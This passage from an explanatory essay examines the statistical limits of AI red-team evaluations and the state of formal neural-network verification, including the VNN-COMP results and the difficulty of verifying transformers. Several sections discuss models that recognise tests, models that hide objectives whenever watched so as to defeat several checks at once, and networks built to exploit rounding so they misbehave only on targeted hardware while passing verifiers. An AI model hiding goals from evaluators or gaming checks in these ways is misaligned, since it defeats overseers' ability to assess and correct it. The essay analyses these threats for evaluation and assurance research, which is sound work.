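$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}.$$

A failure rate above 3 in 10,000 would produce no failures in 10,000 trials less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95 per cent upper bound. For $n$ trials without a failure, the bound is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

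If people use the system 100 million times a day, this bound allows 30,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but testers can't establish that from the test record. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, they would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. But testers often write prompts by varying a few templates, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction, dividing the number of prompts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 10,000 prompts are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly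 100,000 failures a day. Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate.

The calculation also assumes that conditions in use will match those in the tests. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

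Adversaries break this assumption, because they look for the rare input that random tests miss and can then use it every time. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them also breaks it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work.

### Common harms and rare ones

Kaur objects to the view that safety tests are close to worthless, and calculates which conclusions they can support. The method compares two hypotheses, that a system causes harm at rate $p$ or at half that rate. After $n$ trials with no harm, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

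$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model fails on none of them, the odds that its failure rate is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 100 rise about fourteenfold. The same result raises the odds of a rate of 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 by a factor of only about 1.3, so it is weak evidence for distinguishing between rates that low.

| What the testers want | Trials needed if $p$ is 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
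|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system with harm rate $p$ has less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| A clean record shifts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| A clean record shifts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

A regulator might need the hundredfold shift if it started with even odds and thought that deploying the more harmful system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty for harms that occur once in 100 uses but far too few for harms that occur once in 10,000. If 100,000 independent trials is the most that anyone can run, a clean record can't halve the odds once $p$ falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. For such rare harms, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

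Kaur also finds that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 100, it is 1.4 times as strong. But testers would expect about five failures at that rate, so even one failure is fewer than expected and shifts the odds about sevenfold towards the lower rate. Regulators still shouldn't ignore a reproduced failure, since, as Kaur says, it shows that the system is capable of the harm. Clean results can't rule out that capability, however many there are.

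Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer trials. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red team's campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since $0.1/0.9 = 1/9$. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds as much for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the team also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable systems, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore little use unless the team succeeds much less often against acceptable ones.

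To measure the 90 per cent, developers would have to test the red team on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. The figure may also not apply to another team, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that results depend on the team's members, its instructions and the number of rounds of attack.

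### Hidden objectives

Running more tests doesn't help detect an objective that a model always hides during testing. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model without one. The record is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses and doesn't change the odds between them, however many tests are run. But if the model reveals the objective once in 10,000 trials, a large enough test will probably detect it.

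Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside testers usually get. They found an "audit gap", in which many of the frameworks call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or won't escape control, but outside testers mostly see only its outputs. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, so the survey is provisional, although the argument about concealment doesn't depend on the survey. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for bias, specified kinds of robustness, and showing that a model has a capability.

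Seth and Sankarapu want outside testers to examine the model's internals as well, to detect hidden objectives. They cite a study in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. The researchers in that study had access to the model's weights and activations, which outside testers generally lack. A developer might also train a model to satisfy the probe without making it honest. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the science of reading networks is too immature to be enough by itself. If independent testers can't reproduce such results, Seth and Sankarapu would have governments stop asking developers to substantiate claims that nobody can verify.

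Defenders of safety cases can reply that these cases don't rely on behavioural tests alone. To get past Apollo's assessment, a model with a hidden objective would have to perform well under attack, behave well during months of internal use and keep its reasoning free of clues. But a model could defeat all three checks with the single strategy of behaving well whenever anyone might be watching, so reviewers shouldn't treat them as independent. Examining training records is harder to defeat this way because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves when tested.

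### An honest estimate or a proof of the wrong property

Suppose the hospital must choose between two agents. One comes with a proof that its doses never exceed 10 milligrams, but nobody has tested whether it picks the right drug. The other has no proof, but pharmacists checked 10,000 of its prescriptions and found no wrong drug. The hospital fears wrong-drug errors most, and the pharmacists' check puts an upper estimate on how often the second agent makes them. The first agent's proof covers only dose size. If the ward's doctors pick the wrong drug once in 1,000 prescriptions, the tested agent probably does better. The hospital can keep counting errors to see whether the estimate holds, and it can also add a verified dose limiter.

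A bounded estimate is more useful than a proof of the wrong property, but only if the developer reports it honestly. Kaur examined nine public disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Without both numbers, nobody outside the company can calculate a bound.

Estimates also help less when a single failure would be irreversible, as it might be if an AI escaped human control. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A strict regulator would then block every such model, as a certificate requirement would. Westover expects regulators to be lenient instead, because companies will press to continue and the arguments will be confusing, so regulators could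 approve dangerous models.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, share part of this worry. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but an AI can now produce a coherent one that no person understands. They propose that decision-makers document their own understanding in a form that others can test. Regulators could test their reviewers too by giving them safety cases with planted flaws and counting how many of the flaws they find before a deadline.

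The choice between tests, verified infrastructure and mandatory proof depends partly on questions that researchers can answer. What can anyone prove about a neural network, and do the methods that work on small networks extend to large language models? If they don't, can a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model, like the dose limiter's proof, still cover the harms people care about? And if useful certificates are possible, could a government administer a requirement for them, with people to write the specifications, check the proofs and update both as systems change?

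## What can be proved about a neural network today

The infusion pump's dose limiter is already a very small neural network. Its output, $\min(\max(x, 0), 10)$, equals

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10),$$

where ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. A unit that applies this operation to a weighted sum of its inputs is a *neuron*, and many larger networks consist of layers of such neurons. Once training has fixed the weights, the network is an ordinary formula, and people can prove theorems about it. The proof for the limiter needed three cases. A network with a few hundred neurons can have more cases than any computer could list, so a verifier has to find ways to skip nearly all of them.

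### What a verifier tries to prove

Someone chooses a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs. For a network $f$, the verifier then has to prove that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

or find a counterexample, which is an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. If it can do neither in the time allowed, it reports that it doesn't know.

Researchers have mostly studied *robustness*, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Suppose a network assigns an image $x^*$ to class $c$ because output $c$ is the largest. In the form that Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use, the network is robust at $x^*$ if

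$$f_c(x) - f_j(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every class } j \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \|x - x^*\| \le \varepsilon.$$

In most image benchmarks, the condition on the right means that no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A typical $\varepsilon$ is $1/255$, one step on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

Such a proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but they are all near-copies of one picture. It does not show that the network labelled that picture correctly, and it does not apply to the next picture the camera takes. The limits on pixel changes are also artificial. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that real disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering a scene. These can change many pixels by a lot.

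Proofs about controllers are often more useful, because a controller may have only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, so $X$ can include every value they take in use. The simplest property to prove is that the output stays within a safe range. The dose limiter already ensures this for the pump, whichever network controls it, but other properties depend on the network itself. Suppose a small network sets the dose from the drug's concentration in the blood, the patient's weight and a measure of kidney function. Doctors would want it never to raise the dose when only the concentration rises. A limiter can't ensure this, but a verifier could prove it by comparing two copies of the network on inputs that differ only in concentration.

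### A two-neuron network by hand

Take a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$ and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The property to prove is $y \le 1.5$. It holds because $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, but the verifier is not given that fact.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of every quantity. Since $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, so does $-x$. Each neuron's output then lies in $[0, 1]$, so the sum of the two outputs lies in $[0, 2]$. The bound $y \le 2$ is correct but too weak to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which would require $x$ to be both $1$ and $-1$.

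Splitting the input range at zero fixes this. If $x \ge 0$, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first outputs $x$, so $y \le 1$. If $x \le 0$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs $-x$, so again $y \le 1$. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

A better kind of bound avoids the split. Instead of a range for each neuron, the verifier keeps a straight line that lies above the neuron's output. On $[-1, 1]$, the line from the point $(-1, 0)$ to the point $(1, 1)$ lies above ReLU, which gives

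$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

When the verifier adds these, the $x$ terms cancel and leave $y \le 1$. The lines succeed where the ranges failed because they account for both neurons depending on the same $x$. Carrying such bounds from layer to layer is called *bound propagation*. It takes little more computation than running the network a few times, and it runs quickly on graphics chips.

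### Branch and bound

Linear bounds can also be too loose. Consider a different network on the same inputs,

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5),$$

with the property $g(x) \le 0.6$. The largest value is really 0.5, at $x = 0.5$. But the line above the first neuron has the value 0.75 at that point, where the second neuron outputs 0, so the linear bounds can't rule out $g = 0.75$.

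The verifier therefore splits at $x = 0$. For $x \le 0$, both neurons output 0 and so does the network. For $x \ge 0$, the first neuron outputs exactly $x$. The second is still undecided, meaning that its input can be positive or negative, but the verifier can put a line below it. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge \alpha z$. With $\alpha = 0.5$,

$$g(x) \le x - 2 \times 0.5 \times (x - 0.5) = 0.5,$$

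and the property holds in both cases. The choice of slope matters. With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, the bound rises to 1 somewhere in the range and the proof fails. The α in the name of α,β-CROWN, the most successful current verifier, refers to slopes like this one, which it adjusts automatically to tighten the bounds.

This procedure is called *branch and bound*. The verifier computes a bound, stops if the bound proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem into smaller ones and tries again on each. It can split the range of an input, as here, or split on whether a neuron is on or off. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula and the remaining problem is easy.

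With $k$ undecided neurons, there are $2^k$ combinations of on and off, so thirty neurons give about a billion. Good bounds let the verifier skip most of these combinations because they can settle a whole branch before it has split every neuron in it, as they did with the second neuron of $g$. This is not guaranteed for any particular network.

### Why some networks will stay hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample, an input that violates the property being verified, is NP-complete. Szász and colleagues credit this result to a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues. Anyone can confirm a proposed counterexample by running the network, but no known method always finds one quickly.

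A benchmark by Edoardo Manino shows why no known verifier is fast on every network. It turns logic puzzles into networks with a single hidden layer. Each puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and the network can produce a certain output only if some assignment of the variables meets all the conditions. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and computer scientists have spent half a century looking for a method that can do that, without success.

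NP-completeness describes how hard verification is in the worst case. Four verifiers in the latest competition solved all 100 puzzles in the benchmark, which have up to 100 variables each. NP-completeness therefore doesn't show that a useful network is impossible to verify, but it does mean that success on one network is weak evidence about a larger one.

The 2017 work also introduced Reluplex, a verifier that adapted a standard algorithm for linear inequalities to handle ReLU, considering a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tried it on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons in six layers, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One property requires that the network never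 advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

In principle, 300 neurons allow $2^{300}$ combinations. Reluplex needed between seconds and days for each property, and on some it never finished.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In the latest competition, 11 teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Eight teams entered the previous year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost. In the main track, the average time limit per problem ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes, depending on the benchmark.

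The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, by proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Its results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Time limit per problem | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictors of when aircraft parts will wear out | 60,000 to 262,000 | About 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
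| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

On ACAS Xu, three tools solved every problem within two minutes, including those that had once taken days. They proved that the property held for the network being checked in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, which are at least as valuable as the proofs to anyone planning to fly with these networks.

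Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark of tiny text classifiers, and the winner solved every problem in it. Without that benchmark, the winner's overall success rate falls from 94 to 91 per cent. The people who propose the benchmarks also choose problems that current tools have some chance of solving, so the rate doesn't predict success on a network from industry.

The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of the vision transformers, but the winner proved all 18 of the VGG16 properties and only 123 of the 200 for the transformers. Some of the VGG16 properties allow a change to just one pixel, which probably leaves most neurons fixed as on or off. The transformers multiply computed quantities together, and linear bounds on products are looser than bounds on ReLU. They are also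 toy models, with two or three layers and about 60 per cent accuracy, and their designers had simplified a standard operation to make verification easier.

#### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, which makes it much easier to verify but lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and contributed them to the competition. His best ordinary-width network for changes of up to $2/255$ labels 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66.0 per cent. For changes of up to $8/255$, the figures fall to 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Classifiers trained without verification in mind exceed 95 per cent accuracy on the same photographs.

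Even with this training, verification is slow. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems from six such networks, and it ran out of time on 2,994 of them. The competition's benchmark concentrates on the harder problems, and the winner solved 38 of its 60.

These percentages describe a sample of test images, so the claim that 66 per cent of future images will be robust is statistical, even though there is a proof for each image in the sample. A user could instead run the verifier on every new image and reject those without a proof. At these rates, the system would reject many ordinary images, and some checks would take a quarter of an hour.

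### When verifiers are wrong

A verifier is a large program tuned for speed, and it can contain bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know which answer is correct. They normally deduct points for a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-place tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. nnenum had 58 such answers and α,β-CROWN had one. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, mainly because a late bug spoiled the counterexamples it submitted. These counts include bad counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how often the tools claimed to prove something false.

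SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to expose such errors, uses networks trained to have hidden counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find. A tool that claims a proof despite such a counterexample is wrong. The winner's only error and eight of NeuralSAT's occurred on this benchmark.

The vision transformer benchmark had no such trap. A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the transformer benchmark had removed nearly all the images for which they could find a counterexample, and ACT published no proofs that others could check, so nobody could have caught it if some of its claims were false.

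AI makes this problem more pressing. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build its verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors. If AI agents can write competitive verifiers that quickly, regulators may soon receive results from many tools whose code no person has read closely.

#### Arithmetic that breaks a proof

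Other errors come from floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that an attacker who can alter a network may exploit rounding to make a verifier give a false result, and did so with CROWN, a predecessor of the current winner. Szász and colleagues cite a similar attack from 2021 on a verifier that was supposed to be both sound and complete. That verifier gave wrong results because of rounding errors in the optimisation program it relied on.

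Better arithmetic in the verifier would stop these attacks, but it would not solve another problem that Szász and colleagues describe. Most verifiers prove theorems about an ideal network that computes with real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds and is therefore a different mathematical object.

Consider the sum $s = (2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$, which is exactly 1. Single-precision arithmetic has no way to represent $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$, so the computer gets $s = 0$. An attacker could add one neuron to the two-neuron network:

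$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + 500\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s).$$

In exact arithmetic, the new term is always zero and the proof that $y \le 1.5$ is valid, but on a single-precision chip the network outputs at least 500 for every input. A developer who tests the network in double precision, where $s = 1$, will see nothing wrong.

The order of operations can also trigger misbehavior in a network. Graphics chips often add numbers in an order that varies between runs, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of the computing environment and misbehave only in the targeted environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack.

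An honest developer is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, and ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny, but advocates of mandatory proof want protection from dishonest producers. The most direct remedy is to deploy networks that use whole numbers or fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known maximum, and to verify exactly that computation. The competition has dealt with a smaller version of the problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample to satisfy the input limits exactly and ran it on a fixed version of the software. This makes the judgement reproducible, but borderline cases may still come out differently on another machine.

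### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier's counterexample is a certificate that a property fails, and anyone can check it by running the network. Others can check a result that the property holds only if the verifier also outputs its proof.

For the two-neuron network, the proof is short. Call the neurons' outputs $a$ and $b$. A counterexample would have to satisfy

$$a \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad b \le \frac{1-x}{2}, \qquad a + b > 1.5.$$

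The first two inequalities add up to $a + b \le 1$, which contradicts the third. The certificate is the list of multipliers applied to the inequalities before adding them, here 1 and 1. The checker only has to multiply and add, however long the verifier took to find the multipliers. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that this kind of check takes time proportional to the size of the problem and its numbers. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result.

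If the verifier split the problem, the proof is a tree. Each fork records a split, and each end point has its own list of multipliers. The checker confirms that every fork covers both possibilities and every end point leads to a contradiction. If rounding errors led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails at an end point and the user gets a warning. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proofs of this form.

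Even for a small network, the proof tree can be too large to store, because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). A tree that splits fully on 30 neurons has about a billion end points. Some true properties probably have no short proof. If every true property of every network had one, NP and coNP, two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different, would be the same.

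Researchers can still shorten many proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing intermediate results that the verifier recorded but the final argument doesn't use. The shorter proofs take less memory and less time to check, though producing them slows the verifier by a reasonable amount.

#### Who checks the checker

The first checkers for these proofs were not very trustworthy. The one that came with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, was written in C++ and used floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that uses exact arithmetic and is written in a programming language with its own theorem prover, so that researchers could prove the checker correct too. *Proof-Carrying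 Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports the first certified checker for neural-network proofs, though the checker still had to be extended to more verifiers.

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) present a verifier that writes its proofs in Alethe, a format other automated provers already use, so an independent checker can read them. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of their tests and was much faster than comparable tools. But they note that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs at all.

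Established proof checkers can fail too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three of them and in five widely used solvers, the general-purpose programs on which many verifiers depend. Philipp had AI agents write two separate checkers for most proof formats and prove both correct. Where both run, a false proof passes only if both accept it. The defective programs aren't specific to neural networks, but this remedy would carry over to proofs about them.

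VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs, and Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties, but its results are not certificates, because a third party would have to trust the tool or repeat the work with another verifier. For the easier benchmarks, repeating the work is a reasonable substitute for a certificate. Three tools agree on every ACAS Xu property, and they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake, even though they share some methods.

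### What these results could support

A regulator could already demand proofs for small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. Collision-avoidance advisories are the best-established case. Collins Aerospace wants verification methods that aviation authorities might accept, so it contributed the networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. Seven tools solved all 62 problems based on those networks. Some of the properties apply only near particular sensor readings, but others cover whole ranges, for instance by requiring the predicted lifetime to stay within certain limits whenever the sensor readings stay within theirs.

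Networks inside ordinary software are another candidate. Some databases use a small network to predict where a record is stored. If a verifier proves that the prediction is never off by more than 100 places, the database needs to search only 100 places on either side. The winner proved all 194 properties in the benchmark that includes such networks. On power grids, a network can propose how much each generator should produce. A verifier can then bound how far the proposal can exceed the limits of the lines and generators for any demand within a given range.

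The text classifiers from the competition might screen messages before they reach a chatbot, for example to recognise requests for medical advice. The winner refuted 662 of the 1,080 properties, so in most cases some point close to the training sentences gets the wrong label. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proofs don't cover that model.

Engineers would also need a world model to prove anything about the aircraft or the patient. There is little evidence so far of how these methods work in practice. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that limited real-world validation and difficulty scaling to large models were persistent gaps.

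Winning more of the current benchmarks would not change this assessment much. Stronger evidence of progress would be a proof for a camera network with millions of parameters that covered every image in a realistic operating domain, such as all views of a runway in a given range of weather, rather than small changes to selected images. The network would have to be about as accurate as one not trained for verification, and the proof would have to apply to the arithmetic of the chip that runs it and pass an independent checker. It would also require a mathematical description of how a runway looks in conditions such as fog, which may be harder to produce than the proof itself.

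ACT's developers could run a smaller test now by having their tool write out proofs for the 77 transformer properties that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. If a certified checker accepted those proofs, transformer verification would have advanced well beyond the competition's winner, though still on models thousands of times smaller than any chatbot.

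## Why large language models are hard to verify

Large language models are transformers, like the toy vision models that the competition's winner struggled to verify. They produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. They are hard to verify because they are large, they can receive so many possible prompts, and their attention layers loosen a verifier's bounds. There is also no formal description of what they should never do. Faster computers would help with the models' size but would not provide this description.

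### Size

VGG16, the competition's image classifier with 138 million parameters, is one of the largest networks anyone has verified. Some published language models have about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many.

Verification time can also grow much faster than the network. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to certify which token an *attention head* gives the most weight in the second layer of GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. An attention head is the part of a transformer that determines which other tokens to draw on. The attempt took about 22 seconds per prompt for the 124-million-parameter version and about 2,700 seconds for the 355-million-parameter version.

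Long prompts add to the computation required. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, computes much tighter bounds for a single attention head. The main calculation took a median of 22 seconds for a five-token input and 382 seconds for a 13-token input. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, and people give current models prompts of many thousands of tokens.

### Prompts have no small neighbourhood

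With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Image classifiers have even more possible inputs, but verifiers usually check only near-copies of one picture. Near-copies are much harder to define for prompts, because changing "do" to "don't" reverses an instruction. An attacker's prompt also need not resemble any prompt the developers thought of.

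A 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ from it in one token, and a computer can check them all by running the model on each. If two tokens may differ, there are about $4.8 \times 10^{11}$ variants, and checking them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take 15 years.

Verification tools need continuous ranges, so researchers generally define the neighbourhood around a prompt using *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which a transformer first converts each token. The verifier lets these numbers vary slightly. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of 0.001 to 0.002, which they calculate is 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. No other token falls within that range, so the certificate covers only one actual prompt, even though it covers infinitely many lists of numbers.

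They also tried a region up to 3,500 times as wide, which enclosed five paraphrases of the same sentence. In at most 57 per cent of cases, they could certify which token a first-layer head in BERT-tiny, a very small language model, attended to most. This result concerns the head's attention, not the model's answer.

### How attention loosens the bounds

For the token it is processing, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, $q$. For each token $j$ that it can read, it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then calculates

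$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The middle step, the *softmax*, turns the scores $s_j$ into positive weights that add up to 1.

The score multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose one number in the query is $q = x$ and the matching number in the key is $k = -x$, with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. Their product is $-x^2$, which never exceeds 0. A verifier that propagates linear bounds has to replace the product with a flat plane above it, and for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 it can use

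$$qk \le (1 - 2\alpha)(q - k) + 1.$$

Substituting $x$ gives $2(1-2\alpha)x + 1$. Its largest value is 3 if $\alpha = 0$. The best choice, $\alpha = 0.5$, lowers this to 1, which is still above the true maximum of 0.

A GPT-2 head adds 64 such products and divides the sum by 8. If all 64 were like this one, the verifier would have to allow a score of 8 when the true score is never above 0. The softmax exponentiates scores, so the verifier's upper bound on that token's weight relative to the others would be $e^8$, or about 3,000, times the true maximum.

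Errors like this accumulate, because each layer starts from the ranges that the previous layer produced. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares an earlier method, which fixed $\alpha$ at 0 for every product, with a new one that searches for better values. Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested both on ten small transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative, varying the embedding of one word. The two methods certified changes of similar size on one-layer models, but on six-layer models the new method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large.

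#### Whether the softmax is to blame

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, attribute the difficulty to softmax attention. When the verifier knows a separate range for each attention score, their method quickly computes the exact worst case of the softmax step. In the worst case, each score is at the minimum or maximum of its range, and only $n+1$ combinations need checking for $n$ tokens. On small artificial heads, the method certified 18 per cent of cases with four tokens, 0.7 per cent with 16 and none with 32. They also prove that no method can do better using the score ranges alone.

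Their result therefore supports Ataei's argument that the products make verification hard. He proves that if the query is fixed, a computer can efficiently find an attention head's exact worst case when each token varies within a box or an ellipsoid. If the query varies too, the problem over boxes is NP-hard even with two tokens.

Ataei also explains why verifiers' bounds become so loose when they bound one operation at a time. GPT-2 repeatedly normalises lists of 768 numbers, which involves adding up their squared deviations from the mean. An attacker who can change the list only by a limited total amount must divide that amount among the numbers, but a verifier that bounds each square separately must assume that the attacker applies all of it to every number. This inflates its bound on the sum 767-fold. Ataei also examined whole GPT-2 blocks, each of which combines attention with a feed-forward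 network, and focused on the part of the response that a straight-line approximation misses. Standard bound propagation typically overestimated this part by a factor of more than 100.

His own method couples the operations within a head. When every token could change by 0.1 per cent of its length, his method overestimated the worst case by about an eighth as much as the standard method. At 1 per cent, it overestimated by about 1/22 as much. He has not extended the method to whole layers. He also had to correct for rounding, because in an early run on artificial heads the optimisation program returned bounds that were too low in 230 of 60,154 cases.

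### Behaviour that is not a region of outputs

At each step, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A verifier can work with "the most likely next token is not *yes*" because it describes a region of these outputs, but "never helps anyone build a weapon" does not describe such a region. A reply comes from hundreds of steps, with each chosen token fed back into the model. The same help could come in French, as computer code, or in pieces across ten answers that each look innocent, and a paragraph that helps a weapon-maker may also help someone developing a vaccine.

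Even a dose limit is hard to specify formally for a model that writes text. A hospital could ban any number above 10 in front of "mg", but the model could still write "double the usual dose". *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification often cannot handle semantic properties like this one, because they typically have no analytical form.

Engineers could train a second network to classify replies as harmful or acceptable, then try to prove that the language model never produces a reply classified as harmful. This specification would be precise, but the verifier would have to analyse both networks, and the proof would not rule out harmful replies that the second network misclassifies as acceptable. Such misclassification is part of the general difficulty of defining harm, and it would remain a problem even if the language model were small enough to verify easily.

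### Certificates for GPT-2

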